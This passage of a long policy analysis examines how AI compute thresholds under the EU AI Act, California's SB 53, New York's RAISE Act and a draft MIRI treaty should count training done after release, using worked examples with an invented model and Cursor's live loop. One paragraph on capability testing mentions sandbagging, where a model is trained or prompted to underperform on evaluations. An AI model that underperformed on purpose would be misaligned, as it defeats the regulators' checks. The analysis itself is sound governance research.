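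Defenders of a cut-off can also argue that other duties cover the model once it is in use. Ansari describes compute thresholds as a useful pre-screen for potentially capable models, but not a way to govern what happens after training. EU law already requires providers of systemic-risk models to keep assessing and reducing the risks after release and to report serious incidents. The Commission can also put a model below 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. The criteria include the number of business and end users and the tools the model can use. A popular model that improved greatly after release could therefore come under these duties even if nobody counted the compute used to update it.

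These are good reasons to have a figure at release, but they do less to justify ignoring later training, because a regulator could use the release figure for its first check and a running total for later ones.

### The Commission's single lifecycle

Article 51(2) of the AI Act sets no end point for the count, and the words "prior to deployment" appear only in the recital. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent website about the Act, explains that recitals are not binding on their own, but that authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles. The recital's wording also allows later activities to be counted, because lawmakers wrote only that the total "includes" activities before deployment.

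The European Commission's reading of the Act is hard to reconcile with a cut-off at first release. In its guidelines, the Commission uses the word "model" broadly because it finds that developers build models through overlapping steps, which makes it difficult to tell where one model ends and another begins. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run. Any later development by the same provider is part of that lifecycle, "whether before or after the model has been placed on the market", and does not create a new model.

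The Commission also tells providers who expect to stay below 10^25 FLOP to monitor their actual and expected compute throughout the lifecycle, so that they know if the model crosses the threshold. Monitoring compute after release would have little point if that compute could never count. The Commission was aware of the recital, because it quotes the words "prior to deployment" in its annex, but the general rule it then gives for counting compute has no such limit.

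Treating all versions as one model reduces the documentation a developer has to prepare. A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours releases about 1,750 a year. If each were a new model, each would need separate documentation. Under the Commission's approach, the developer prepares one set and keeps it up to date.

The single lifecycle also helps providers of models released before August 2025, because the Commission gives them extra time to comply and applies it to a model's whole lifecycle. If every update created a new model, a provider would lose the extra time with its first update after August 2025.

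The lifecycle also suggests how to treat the earlier case of a provider that trains 2,000 adapters for its customers. The same provider develops all of them from one pre-training run, so they would belong to one model with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the Commission does not discuss adapters, and a provider could reply that an adapter for one law firm adds nothing to the capabilities that other customers get.

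Cursor's position is different because it built Composer on another developer's open-weight model. The Commission applies a separate test to companies that modify someone else's model, based on how much compute the modification takes.

### The definitions in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which created the state's frontier AI law, addresses later training in its definition. The compute total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. "Subsequent" here means after the original training run, whether or not the model has been released.

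The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats word for word the sentence on what to count from California's definition. The bill dates from 6 January 2026, the day lawmakers introduced the amendment that the governor signed in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. IRMI's article on the law, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, gives the definition in the same words.

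Cursor's live loop uses reinforcement learning, so this kind of update falls within the wording. A developer seems to have only a weak argument that a single five-hour update is too small to be a "material" modification, because lawmakers named reinforcement learning specifically and wrote "any". Hundreds of small updates can also add up to a large change. Neither state's definition settles the harder question of whether "computing for" reinforcement learning covers only the updates or also the passes that produced the answers.

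Both laws attach a separate duty to release, requiring a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report. A developer could therefore release many checkpoints without a new report while the compute used to produce them kept adding to the total.

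### A new deployment every five hours

For an ordinary model, the period "prior to deployment" has a fairly clear end. In a live loop, each update comes after one checkpoint is deployed and before the next one is, so there are at least three ways to apply the phrase.

Suppose training the coding assistant took 9 × 10^24 FLOP before it first reached customers. The developer counts only updates, which take 1.25 × 10^23 FLOP per five-hour cycle.

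If the count stops when the developer first releases the model to customers, the total stays at 9 × 10^24 FLOP permanently. This is the most natural reading of the recital if "the model" is one thing that the developer deploys once. It also resembles the Act's definition of placing a model on the market, which refers to the "first making available". But the recital uses "deployment", which the Act does not define.

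If "release" means the release of each checkpoint, the count stops at each release and resumes for the next checkpoint. The compute for each update counts because the update improves the next checkpoint before that checkpoint is deployed. The total carries over because the new checkpoint inherits the old weights and the compute behind them. The total reaches 10^25 FLOP after eight updates and exceeds it with the ninth, 45 hours after launch.

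With no cut-off, the developer counts every update, whether or not a release follows. For the coding assistant, this gives the same total as counting up to each checkpoint. The two methods differ when there is no clear release. The CLaaS prototype loads new weights into the serving model while people are using it, and an online image classifier can change its weights after every picture. A developer counting up to each release would have to decide whether each of these changes is a deployment, but a developer counting every update would not.

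A supporter of the first-release reading could object that counting up to each checkpoint makes "prior to deployment" almost meaningless, since nearly every update comes before some later release. Lawmakers also knew that AI can change in use, since the Act's definition of an AI system covers systems that may show "adaptiveness after deployment". But "prior to deployment" still has a purpose under the checkpoint count, because it excludes ordinary inference, which doesn't improve any later version.

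The first-release reading has its own difficulty, because the date of first release can be unclear. The European Commission regards a model as on the market once people in the EU can reach it through an interface or an app. Even a model that a company uses only internally can count, if that use is essential to a service for others. California and New York define "deploy" more narrowly, excluding access that a developer gives third parties mainly to develop or evaluate the model. xAI's two-week trial of Grok 4.1, for example, might have been a release under the EU's definition but not under the two states'. A company that runs a free service mainly to collect training data could argue that it has not deployed the model.

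The legal texts do not all support the same reading, and they differ in force.

| Text | Reading it best supports | How firmly |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | No cut-off | Weakly: the article is binding, but it is silent about when the count ends |
| AI Act, recital 111 | First release | Weakly: a recital guides interpretation, and "includes" allows for other compute |
| Commission's guidelines | No cut-off | Clearly, but the guidelines are not binding |
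| California's SB 53 | No cut-off | Firmly: the definition is binding and covers later training |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No cut-off | Firmly, once the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In the EU, only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. A provider that stopped counting at first release could cite the recital there, but it would be setting one phrase against the reading the Commission uses to enforce the Act. In California, the provider would have to argue against the definition itself.

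### Releasing early and training later

The main objection to a cut-off is that it rewards a developer for releasing a model early and doing more of the training afterwards. After a year of daily updates, the coding assistant's training would have used about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the California threshold. With a cut-off at first release, the developer would still report 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

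Developers used to have little training they could postpone until after release. Heim and colleagues estimate that one form of fine-tuning for Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the compute for pre-training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after pre-training, mainly to improve its reasoning. A developer planning a similar model with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could complete the first 80%, release the result as an ordinary chatbot at 9.6 × 10^24, and do the reasoning training later. The reported figure would then be below the EU threshold even though the total was above it. The later training could also improve the model much more than the extra compute suggests, because capability is less closely tied to compute after pre-training.

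Commercial pressures limit this strategy. An unfinished model may lose customers to better ones, and a developer that hopes to learn from its users needs people to use the model. But a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP can already be useful, so these pressures would not always prevent it.

Defenders of the cut-off reply that a developer's duties continue after release. This is a good answer for a model already above the threshold. The European Commission expects the provider to assess systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. These duties would still apply after further training, so it would matter little that the reported figure had stopped rising.

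The reply fails for a model released just below the threshold, which is the case the objection is about. The duty to assess systemic risks applies only to models in the systemic-risk class, so it never begins if later training can't move a model into that class. The provider must still keep its technical documentation current, unless an open-source exemption applies, but that is much less than continually assessing the model's dangers. The Commission could designate the model individually, though it would first have to notice how much the model had improved.

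A modified cut-off could also count training that the developer had already planned at release. Existing rules already take some planned compute into account. The Commission asks providers to estimate cumulative compute before pre-training begins and to include compute that "will contribute" to the model's capabilities. The California Legislature defined a frontier developer partly by the computing power it "intends to use". For continuous training, Heim and colleagues suggest acting when a provider commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

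This would catch the developer that releases a chatbot with its reasoning training already scheduled. It would work less well for a live loop, where the amount of training depends on how many people use the product. The developer of the coding assistant might forecast 10 million requests a day at launch and then get 100 million. Its forecast of training compute for the first year would then be about 2 × 10^26 FLOP too low, and correcting it would mean counting after release.

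## The case for relying on something other than training compute

Some researchers doubt the assumption behind every counting rule, that a correct total would give a regulator useful information about the model. A model's abilities now depend partly on how much computation it uses to answer each question, so a powerful system can stay below a training threshold no matter how carefully its developer counts.

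*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes two abilities that regulators stand to lose. When progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, they could follow the companies buying huge amounts of chips and energy, and roughly predict what the next model could do.

### Ord's two uses of inference

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, separates inference used in deployment from inference used to make training data.

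In deployment, a model can use more computation on a hard question by writing out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first well-known model of this kind. Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the result with ordinary training:

effective scale = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 10,000 times the usual inference, or four orders of magnitude more, scores 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, close to a model that took 10^27 FLOP to train. Its training compute is below the EU and American thresholds, but it could perform like a model above both. Ord acknowledges that many techniques stop helping after a certain point, and that a model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference.

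Ord sees serious problems with adding inference to the threshold. Existing thresholds are meant to identify "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". If inference counted, the same weights could be below the threshold for a customer who wants quick answers and above it for one who pays for long reasoning. Counting the total inference across all answers would be no better, since Ord's argument concerns the computation behind a single answer. A hundred million short answers don't make a model any better at the next question unless somebody trains on them.

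The other use of inference is inside training, as in AlphaGo Zero, where the network learned from its own searches and then guided better ones. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification. By the end of training, the system had an estimated playing rating of 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The lower rating is roughly that of a human professional, so the network's weights now held much of what the searches had found.

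Ord treats this kind of inference as part of training compute, and expects it to count towards the EU AI Act's threshold. He worries more about timing, because the Act requires oversight only once a company puts the model on the market. A company could greatly improve a model in private before anyone outside knew.

Ord does not discuss models that learn from their users, but such a model can use long reasoning both to give the customer a better answer and, through training on that answer, to teach the next version to produce it with less reasoning. Secrecy is less of a problem here, since customers use each new version. The harder problem is that the same reasoning improves both the system's current performance and the model's future ability, and no single compute total describes both.

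Later in 2025 Ord revised the essay as a technical report for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. In the essay, he had described inference in deployment as "breaking" the strategy of compute thresholds. In the report, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) writes that inference in deployment "complicates" the strategy, and that regulators need not abandon thresholds. The most capable systems will probably still be those with a lot of training compute, because they benefit from extra inference too. He also notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already requires developers to take inference into account when they assess risks.

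Both versions suggest a second, lower threshold, such as 10^24 FLOP, for models whose later training prepares them to use a lot of inference. A regulator could extend this to any model that its developer keeps updating with user data. The regulator would need to know only whether the developer was making these updates, not how much compute they used. Ord's reservation would still apply, since each added condition makes the rule more complex and the boundary less clear.

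### A separate limit on later training

Another response is to keep compute as the measure but give later training its own limit. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than people until it can be made safe. The draft has three limits:

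- A developer needs approval for any training run above 10^22 FLOP.
- Nobody may carry out a post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. This covers training after a model's pre-training, and any further training of a model that existed before the treaty.
- Nobody may carry out any training run above 10^24 FLOP.

The middle limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP each. They have published the weights of many of these models, so governments can't stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think governments could prevent large modifications. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, and MIRI's is the only one that bans post-training above a fixed amount. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a more basic disagreement over whether compute thresholds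 should include post-training and inference.

A live loop clearly falls within the draft, which defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters and names reinforcement learning as an example. But the limits apply to each run, so how they apply to a live loop depends on whether a series of updates is one run or many. The table applies the limits to the coding assistant at three levels of use, counting only updates.

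| Requests per day | FLOP in one five-hour update | If each update is a separate run | If the whole loop is one run, time to reach 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 6.3 × 10^21 | No approval needed | 80 hours |
| 10 million | 1.25 × 10^22 | Approval needed | 40 hours |
| 100 million | 1.25 × 10^23 | Prohibited | 4 hours |

If each update counts as a separate run, the developer with five million requests a day could train all year without asking permission and use about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, 110 times the limit for a single post-training run.

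The approval process does not suit a live loop either. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the training facility and approve each run in writing, so the developer with 10 million requests would need their approval every five hours. If the whole loop counts as one run, the developer must report all its training data before starting, when its users have not yet produced it. The treaty's technical body might be able to write special rules for such loops, since it could approve small changes in advance or exempt activities it considers safe.

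A separate limit at least stops a huge pre-training total from hiding what happens later. Its main weakness is that it doesn't settle whether served passes count as training. The definition of training in Scher and colleagues' draft includes "iterative self-play", where a model generates its own practice data, so one could argue that served passes count when they play the same role. The definition doesn't address answers served to customers.

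### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider what should happen if models learn continuously after deployment. They warn that counting all the compute used to run the models would make thresholds too broad to separate more capable models from less capable ones. Lawmakers could instead take account of how densely weight updates occur during initial training and during use, but they would then have to define a boundary between the two that may hardly exist in practice. A few months earlier, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball wrote that continual learning could make "the model" an outdated unit for regulation.

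They propose regulating the company instead. In their sample wording, the law covers a developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much this year. The developer might then have to disclose regularly whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models. It would also disclose decisions likely to make a model substantially more capable, regardless of whether it called the result a new model or an update.

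This approach suits a company that releases a checkpoint every five hours, because nobody has to decide when one model ends and another begins. In a GovAI report, Ord also sees some merit in it as a way to learn about a company's unreleased models.

A version of the dual-use problem remains, because the developer still has to decide whether a served pass is a research cost. But that decision will rarely affect whether the developer reaches a $1 billion trigger. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations of training compute cost about $70 million. At that price, the coding assistant's serving compute of 2 × 10^23 FLOP a day would cost about $51 million a year. Serving often uses chips less efficiently than training, so the real figure could be higher, but it would still be a small part of $1 billion.

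A developer might try to avoid the trigger by splitting its spending among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried about this, because banking and labour law already have tests for whether companies are under common control, and few companies work at the frontier.

They are more concerned about the risk of covering too little. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, a company that spends far less than $1 billion could develop them, and they admit they have no very good answer to that problem. Learning from deployment could make this more likely, because a small company can start from someone else's open-weight model and improve it with data from a popular product, without paying for a large pre-training run.

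### Testing what the model can do

Regulators could also ignore inputs and test the model's abilities directly. It would then not matter whether an ability came from pre-training, a user's feedback or a longer chain of reasoning, as long as the test allowed as much reasoning as the product does. Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on abilities, but chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

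That objection has less force against a model that learns in use, because a version to test always exists. But the test results soon go out of date, and thoroughly evaluating each of the roughly 1,750 checkpoints a year would be impractical. Heim and Koessler suggest repeating evaluations periodically and whenever an improved version amounts to a new model family. Only the periodic evaluations help much with a model that learns in use, because its many small updates may never be called a new family.

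Heim and colleagues list several problems with benchmark thresholds. Results can change with the wording of a prompt, and a model may fail a task that it could do with better instructions. Developers can also train or prompt a model to do badly on purpose, called sandbagging. The tested model may also differ from the deployed one. In a live loop, the two will match for only a few hours unless the developer pauses updates.

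Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that using dangerous abilities as the trigger also gives developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring new legal duties. This matters because regulators still depend heavily on developers' own research to learn what new models can do. Requiring every large developer to run regular tests would reduce the problem, but regulators would then need another measure, such as spending or compute, to decide which developers must run them.

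### Duties attached to the service

Duties could also apply to the running service, whichever version of the model it uses. Ansari sorted twenty ways to govern AI while it is running into monitoring, verification and enforcement. He compared them with the products of four large providers and found that fifteen already had a commercial basis. These include counting the tokens in each request, filtering outputs, controlling what an AI agent may do, and shutting down a deployment.

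Some of these would be useful for a model that learns from its users. All four providers already report reasoning tokens separately from those in the visible answer. An auditor could use such records to check whether a company had made its model reason longer once it began training on the results. Limits on an agent's permissions would also stay in place when the weights changed.

Other mechanisms depend on knowing exactly which model is running. One uses special hardware to certify that a particular model produced an answer. In another, the provider proves this mathematically without revealing the weights. Either would need a new reference version after every update, and a system like the CLaaS prototype changes its weights while people are using it. Ansari estimates that the hardware method is two to three years from general use and the proofs five to ten.

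The main weakness of these controls is that they depend on the provider's cooperation. Ansari's ratings record whether the basic technology is on sale, not whether a regulator could rely on it, and he found no mechanism adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can remove safeguards trained into its weights, although controls outside the model may survive. A live loop continually fine-tunes the model, so a developer might weaken the trained-in safeguards by accident.

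Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy much more than monitoring a training run does. And someone has to decide which services are important enough to watch this closely.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds think training compute is well suited to choosing which models to examine. Heim and Koessler (2024) accept that it is a "very crude proxy" for risk, because the links from compute to prediction error, from error to capability and from capability to risk are all imperfect. They would therefore use a threshold only to identify models for further scrutiny. The safeguards a developer needed would then depend on the results of evaluations.

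*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise gives compute, capability and risk thresholds separate functions, and says that none can replace the others. A filter that misses some dangerous models can still be useful if there is another way to catch them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk on grounds other than compute. Heim and colleagues rely on this power when replying to critics who say small models are catching up with large ones. Ord notes that California's law includes no such power.

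Heim and Koessler also have a simple answer to the question of what to count. They would measure pre-training alone, and leave out fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and everything after release. They give three reasons:

- The research linking compute to performance measured pre-training.
- Later training used little compute, usually about 1% as much as pre-training and at most about 14% in the large cases they knew of.
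- Developers fine-tune models so often that measuring each version again would be a heavy burden.

The second reason has weakened considerably since 2024. Ord writes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training to develop Grok 4 in 2025. Heim's own later study for the Commission's science service counts much of what the 2024 paper leaves out. The third reason is still strong, and a live loop is an extreme example of it.

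In 2024, Heim and Koessler recognised that improvements after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They expected evaluations to detect these gains. But if a model starts below the compute threshold, their proposed rules may never require an evaluation, so a regulator would have to set the threshold low enough to allow for later gains.

A lower threshold covers more models, and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP already covers more each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above it in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, with a middle estimate of 165. A threshold that moved with the frontier would cover a steadier number of new models each year. Kumar and Manning expect about 14 to 16 a year if it covered models within a factor of ten of the largest training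 run to date.

Heim and Koessler also suggest combining training compute with the number of users. The EU similarly imposes extra duties on online platforms once they reach 45 million monthly users there. The usual objection, that nobody knows a model's audience before release, matters less for learning that happens after release. The number of users also limits how much feedback a deployed model can learn from, so it would show roughly where such learning could be fastest.

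### Does computation after release predict capability?

The case against relying on training compute depends partly on how much a model gains from computation after release and whether that gain is predictable. The clearest data are on models that reason for longer without changing their weights.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) tests Ord's argument using public benchmark results. It groups the results by the model's estimated training compute and the number of tokens it generated, then averages the ten best scores in each group. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed roughly 111,000 tokens, while models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million.

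Ruiloba Portilla describes this difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either figure is near Ord's rule of thumb that using a tenth of the training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute. Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute. If the model with ten times the training compute had about three times as many parameters, it would use three times as much compute per token, and the real difference in inference compute would be less than a factor of five.

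Ord and Ruiloba Portilla therefore roughly agree on the exchange rate between training and inference compute, but not on how far inference can replace training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens in every period he studied. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any given number of tokens. Both findings make it less likely that a model with 10^24 FLOP of training could match one with 10^27 just by reasoning for longer, although the number of tokens models can use productively has generally grown.

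The benefit also varied by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight OpenAI models released on the same day. The larger one had taken nine times as much compute to train. It gained about five times as much as the smaller one from additional reasoning on SciCode, a scientific programming test, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of AI agents.

These results support keeping training compute as a filter, but the training figures for most closed models are estimates, and the benchmarks mainly cover subjects with checkable answers. The analysis also leaves out systems that generate many answers and select the best, one of the main ways to use a lot of inference compute.

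Reinforcement learning does change the weights, and the evidence on it is mixed. When OpenAI announced o1, it published a chart showing that the model's score on a mathematics competition rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning. So more compute can bring fairly steady gains within one project.

Compute predicts performance much less reliably across different projects. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that o3-mini, a small reasoning model that they think probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. Grok 4 used about 10^26 FLOP for post-training alone, but Ord judged that its performance had not improved significantly and suggested that reinforcement learning may be very inefficient at this scale. He calls this evidence inconclusive, and the models also differed in their data and starting points. Still, a regulator that knew only how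 much compute each project used for later training could not have predicted which would gain more from it.

Experiments with models that keep learning also show the FLOP total rising in every case, even when the model got worse. In the CLaaS experiment, the best training method did far better than the others with the same model and scenarios, and one of the others collapsed because it reused examples too often. With in-cell learning, a model stored new facts but got worse at everyday reasoning.

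A gain in general ability is also easy to confuse with a better fit to one product. Cursor's Tab model improved mainly by withholding suggestions that programmers would have rejected. Composer's live training increased the share of its edits that stayed in users' code, which could mean that it had become a better programmer or had learned what Cursor's customers like. A regulator would care much more about better programming, because it might also help the model find and exploit security flaws.

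A developer could separate the two by keeping a copy of the model as released. Every month or so, it would give that copy and the current version the same tests, unrelated to the product, with the same tools and the same limit on reasoning. Dividing the difference in scores by the compute used for updates would show how much general ability the live training had added per FLOP. To find out whether users' feedback was responsible, the developer could train a third copy on ordinary data with the same amount of compute.

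Cursor already tests each new checkpoint before release, so it has much of what it would need to measure how much capability a given amount of live training adds. Outsiders can't work this out from Cursor's published A/B test, because it measured how customers responded to the product rather than general ability.

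## What each rule reports for the same model, and whether the figure can be checked

A regulator that uses training compute as a first filter needs a figure for each model. The same model can be above or below a threshold depending on the counting rule, and some totals are much easier to check than others.

### One invented model under each rule

This example uses an invented model with 100 billion active parameters. Its developer used 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train it before release, 2 × 10^24 FLOP below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. The model processes 10^13 tokens for users each month. The developer logs a random 20% of this traffic, scores the logged answers by how users responded, and trains once on the highest-scoring quarter, which is 5% of all traffic.

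| Computation | Tokens per month | FLOP per token | FLOP per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 5 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Served passes behind the trained tokens | 5 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 | 10^23 |
| Served passes behind all logged tokens | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^11 | 4 × 10^23 |
| All served passes | 10^13 | 2 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^24 |

Each row of served passes includes the one above it, so a developer adds only one of those rows to the updates. Dividing 2 × 10^24 FLOP by the monthly addition gives the number of months the model takes to reach 10^25 FLOP.

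| Rule | Added per month | Months to reach 10^25 | Total after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at first release | 0 | Never | 8 × 10^24 |
| Update-only | 3 × 10^23 | 6.7 | 1.16 × 10^25 |
| Contribution, trained tokens | 4 × 10^23 | 5 | 1.28 × 10^25 |
| Contribution, all logged tokens | 7 × 10^23 | 2.9 | 1.64 × 10^25 |
| Contribution, all served tokens | 2.3 × 10^24 | 0.9 | 3.56 × 10^25 |

The contribution rule has three rows because people who accept it can still disagree about how much unused traffic to include. The row for logged tokens is closest to the Commission's example of a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on ten.

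Under every rule except the cut-off, the model crosses the threshold within seven months. The choice among those rules therefore mainly affects the crossing date, unless the developer replaces the model quickly. A model withdrawn after four months would have crossed under only the two broadest counts. The differences are much larger at the American threshold of 10^26 operations, which the model would reach in a little over three years if all served passes counted, but in more than 25 years if only updates counted.

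### How the assumptions change the dates

The next table shows how many months the model takes to reach 10^25 FLOP when the developer trains on different shares of traffic. The logged share stays at 20%.

| Share trained on | Update-only | Trained tokens | All logged tokens | All served tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 25 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 6.7 | 5 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
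| 20% | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

If s is the share of traffic used for training, the broadest count grows 1 + 1/(3s) times as fast as the narrowest. It grows 34 times as fast when s is 1%, but less than three times as fast when s is 20%. So the choice of rule matters most for a popular model that trains on a small share of its traffic.

The example also assumes that traffic stays constant, that the trainer uses each token once, and that no other model grades the answers. Changing these assumptions can matter as much as changing the rule:

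- If the trainer used each token four times, the updates alone would reach the threshold in 1.7 months. Adding the passes behind those tokens would shorten this only to 1.5.
- If a grading model of the same size read every logged token, it would add 4 × 10^23 FLOP a month. The count for logged tokens would then reach the threshold in 1.8 months instead of 2.9.
- If the developer trained only a LoRA adapter, at 4N FLOP per token, the update-only count would take 10 months.

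Because of caching, a token on a customer's bill may also involve almost no new computation. When a user sends the same long file with every request, the software can process it once, store the results, and skip most of that work later. If 80% of the tokens served were cached in this way, all served passes together would take about 4 × 10^23 FLOP a month instead of 2 × 10^24.

Some learning methods do not fit the division into a 2N served pass and a 6N update. *DuoCL* (Arockiaraj, Parikh and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers that receive pictures faster than they can train on them. To classify a picture, the network turns it into a list of numbers called features. Once the correct label arrives, the software adds these features to two running totals, from which it periodically calculates new weights for the final layer. It runs backward passes only on a sample of recent pictures,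 to adjust the earlier layers. Across four datasets and three compute budgets, this method was on average 9.67 percentage points more accurate than the best method that relied on backward passes alone.

In DuoCL, much of the training uses the served pass as its forward pass. A developer applying the update-only rule would have to decide whether to count that pass, because there is no separate one to count instead.

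### Ten trillion tokens a month is modest

Google launched its model Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. By 4 December it had processed 100 trillion tokens through Google's API, the interface that other companies' software uses, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026). That is more than six trillion tokens a day, so Neon took less than two days to process as many tokens as the invented model processes in a month. Google's API traffic for all its models had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). That is about 1.4 × 10^15 tokens a month, or 140 times the invented model's traffic.

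If the invented model had Neon's traffic and its developer still trained on 5% of it, updates alone would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 11 days. Counting all served passes would shorten this to a day and a half. This compares only traffic volume, since Google may not train on these requests.

Traffic was much lower a few years ago, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or three trillion a month. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, which cites his statement, argues that a laboratory should spend similar amounts on training and inference because it can partly substitute one for the other. If a single model followed this pattern over its lifetime, counting every served pass would roughly double its compute total, even if it learned nothing from users. In the example, serving overtakes the original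 training after four months.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The figures above come from the architecture-based method, which multiplies the number of tokens processed by the operations each token needs. This simple formula is usually good enough. Erben, Heim and colleagues tested it on Llama 3.1 405B in their study for the Joint Research Centre. It gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and a detailed calculation that allowed for long texts gave a figure only about 6% higher.

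The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually achieve. The European Commission used this formula for one of its small reference models, which took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the result is about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the Commission had assumed 30%, the estimate would have been about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

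Suppose the invented model also runs on H100s, which peak at about 10^15 FLOP per second. If training achieves 40% of the peak, the run before release needed 8,000 chips for 29 days. Serving often achieves less, because chips spend much of their time reading weights from memory. If serving achieves 10%, the developer needs about 7,700 chips to serve users, plus the equivalent of 290 chips running all month for the updates.

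An auditor who knew only that the company ran 8,000 chips all month would have to guess their average utilisation. Each percentage point equals about 2 × 10^23 FLOP a month, so an error of 1.5 points would be as large as the compute used for all the updates. The auditor therefore couldn't tell from the hardware figures alone whether the company had trained on its users' data.

Erben and colleagues would require providers to report both estimates, and would compare their geometric mean with the threshold. An annex to their study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which makes little difference here. If the hardware estimate for the invented model's original training were 1.4 times the architecture estimate, the average difference they found, it would be 1.12 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. The geometric mean would be 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and updates would take the model over the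 threshold in less than two months instead of 6.7.

### An error margin wider than the gap

The European Commission's 30% error margin applies to the figure the provider reports, whichever estimation method it uses. If the provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could be from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. The invented model could therefore be over the threshold at release, even though its developer had reported a lower figure in good faith. If the true figure were 5.6 × 10^24, updates alone would need almost 15 months to take it over the threshold.

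A provider must report its best judgement of the figure and document its method, assumptions and uncertainty. The margin does not entitle it to subtract 30%. The Commission says providers need some latitude, for example when they make estimates before training ends. That reason is weaker for a live loop, because the developer can count the tokens in each update as it happens.

The margin also makes it hard to infer from a total which rule the developer used. After 2.9 months, the invented model's total reaches 10^25 FLOP if the developer counts the passes behind all logged tokens, and about 8.9 × 10^24 if it counts only updates. The broader total is 13% higher, well within the margin, so an auditor would need to see what the developer had included.

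Large discrepancies would be easier to notice, and Erben and colleagues suggest treating a more than tenfold difference between two estimates as evidence of non-compliance. But even after a year, the invented model's broadest total is only about 4.5 times its release figure, so a developer could leave out all compute since release without failing that test.

### Chips that serve and train

Erben and colleagues generally prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple, works for any training technique, and reveals less about a company's methods. But a hardware total gives only the amount of computation, not what each operation was for. They conclude that only the architecture-based method is detailed enough for a rule that treats techniques differently.

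Sharing chips makes this worse. According to Erben and colleagues, current tools cannot measure each process's GPU utilisation when several run at once. The processes may also use different number formats. A chip can often do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the auditor may not know which peak speed to use. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format on the chip, but this could overestimate the total.

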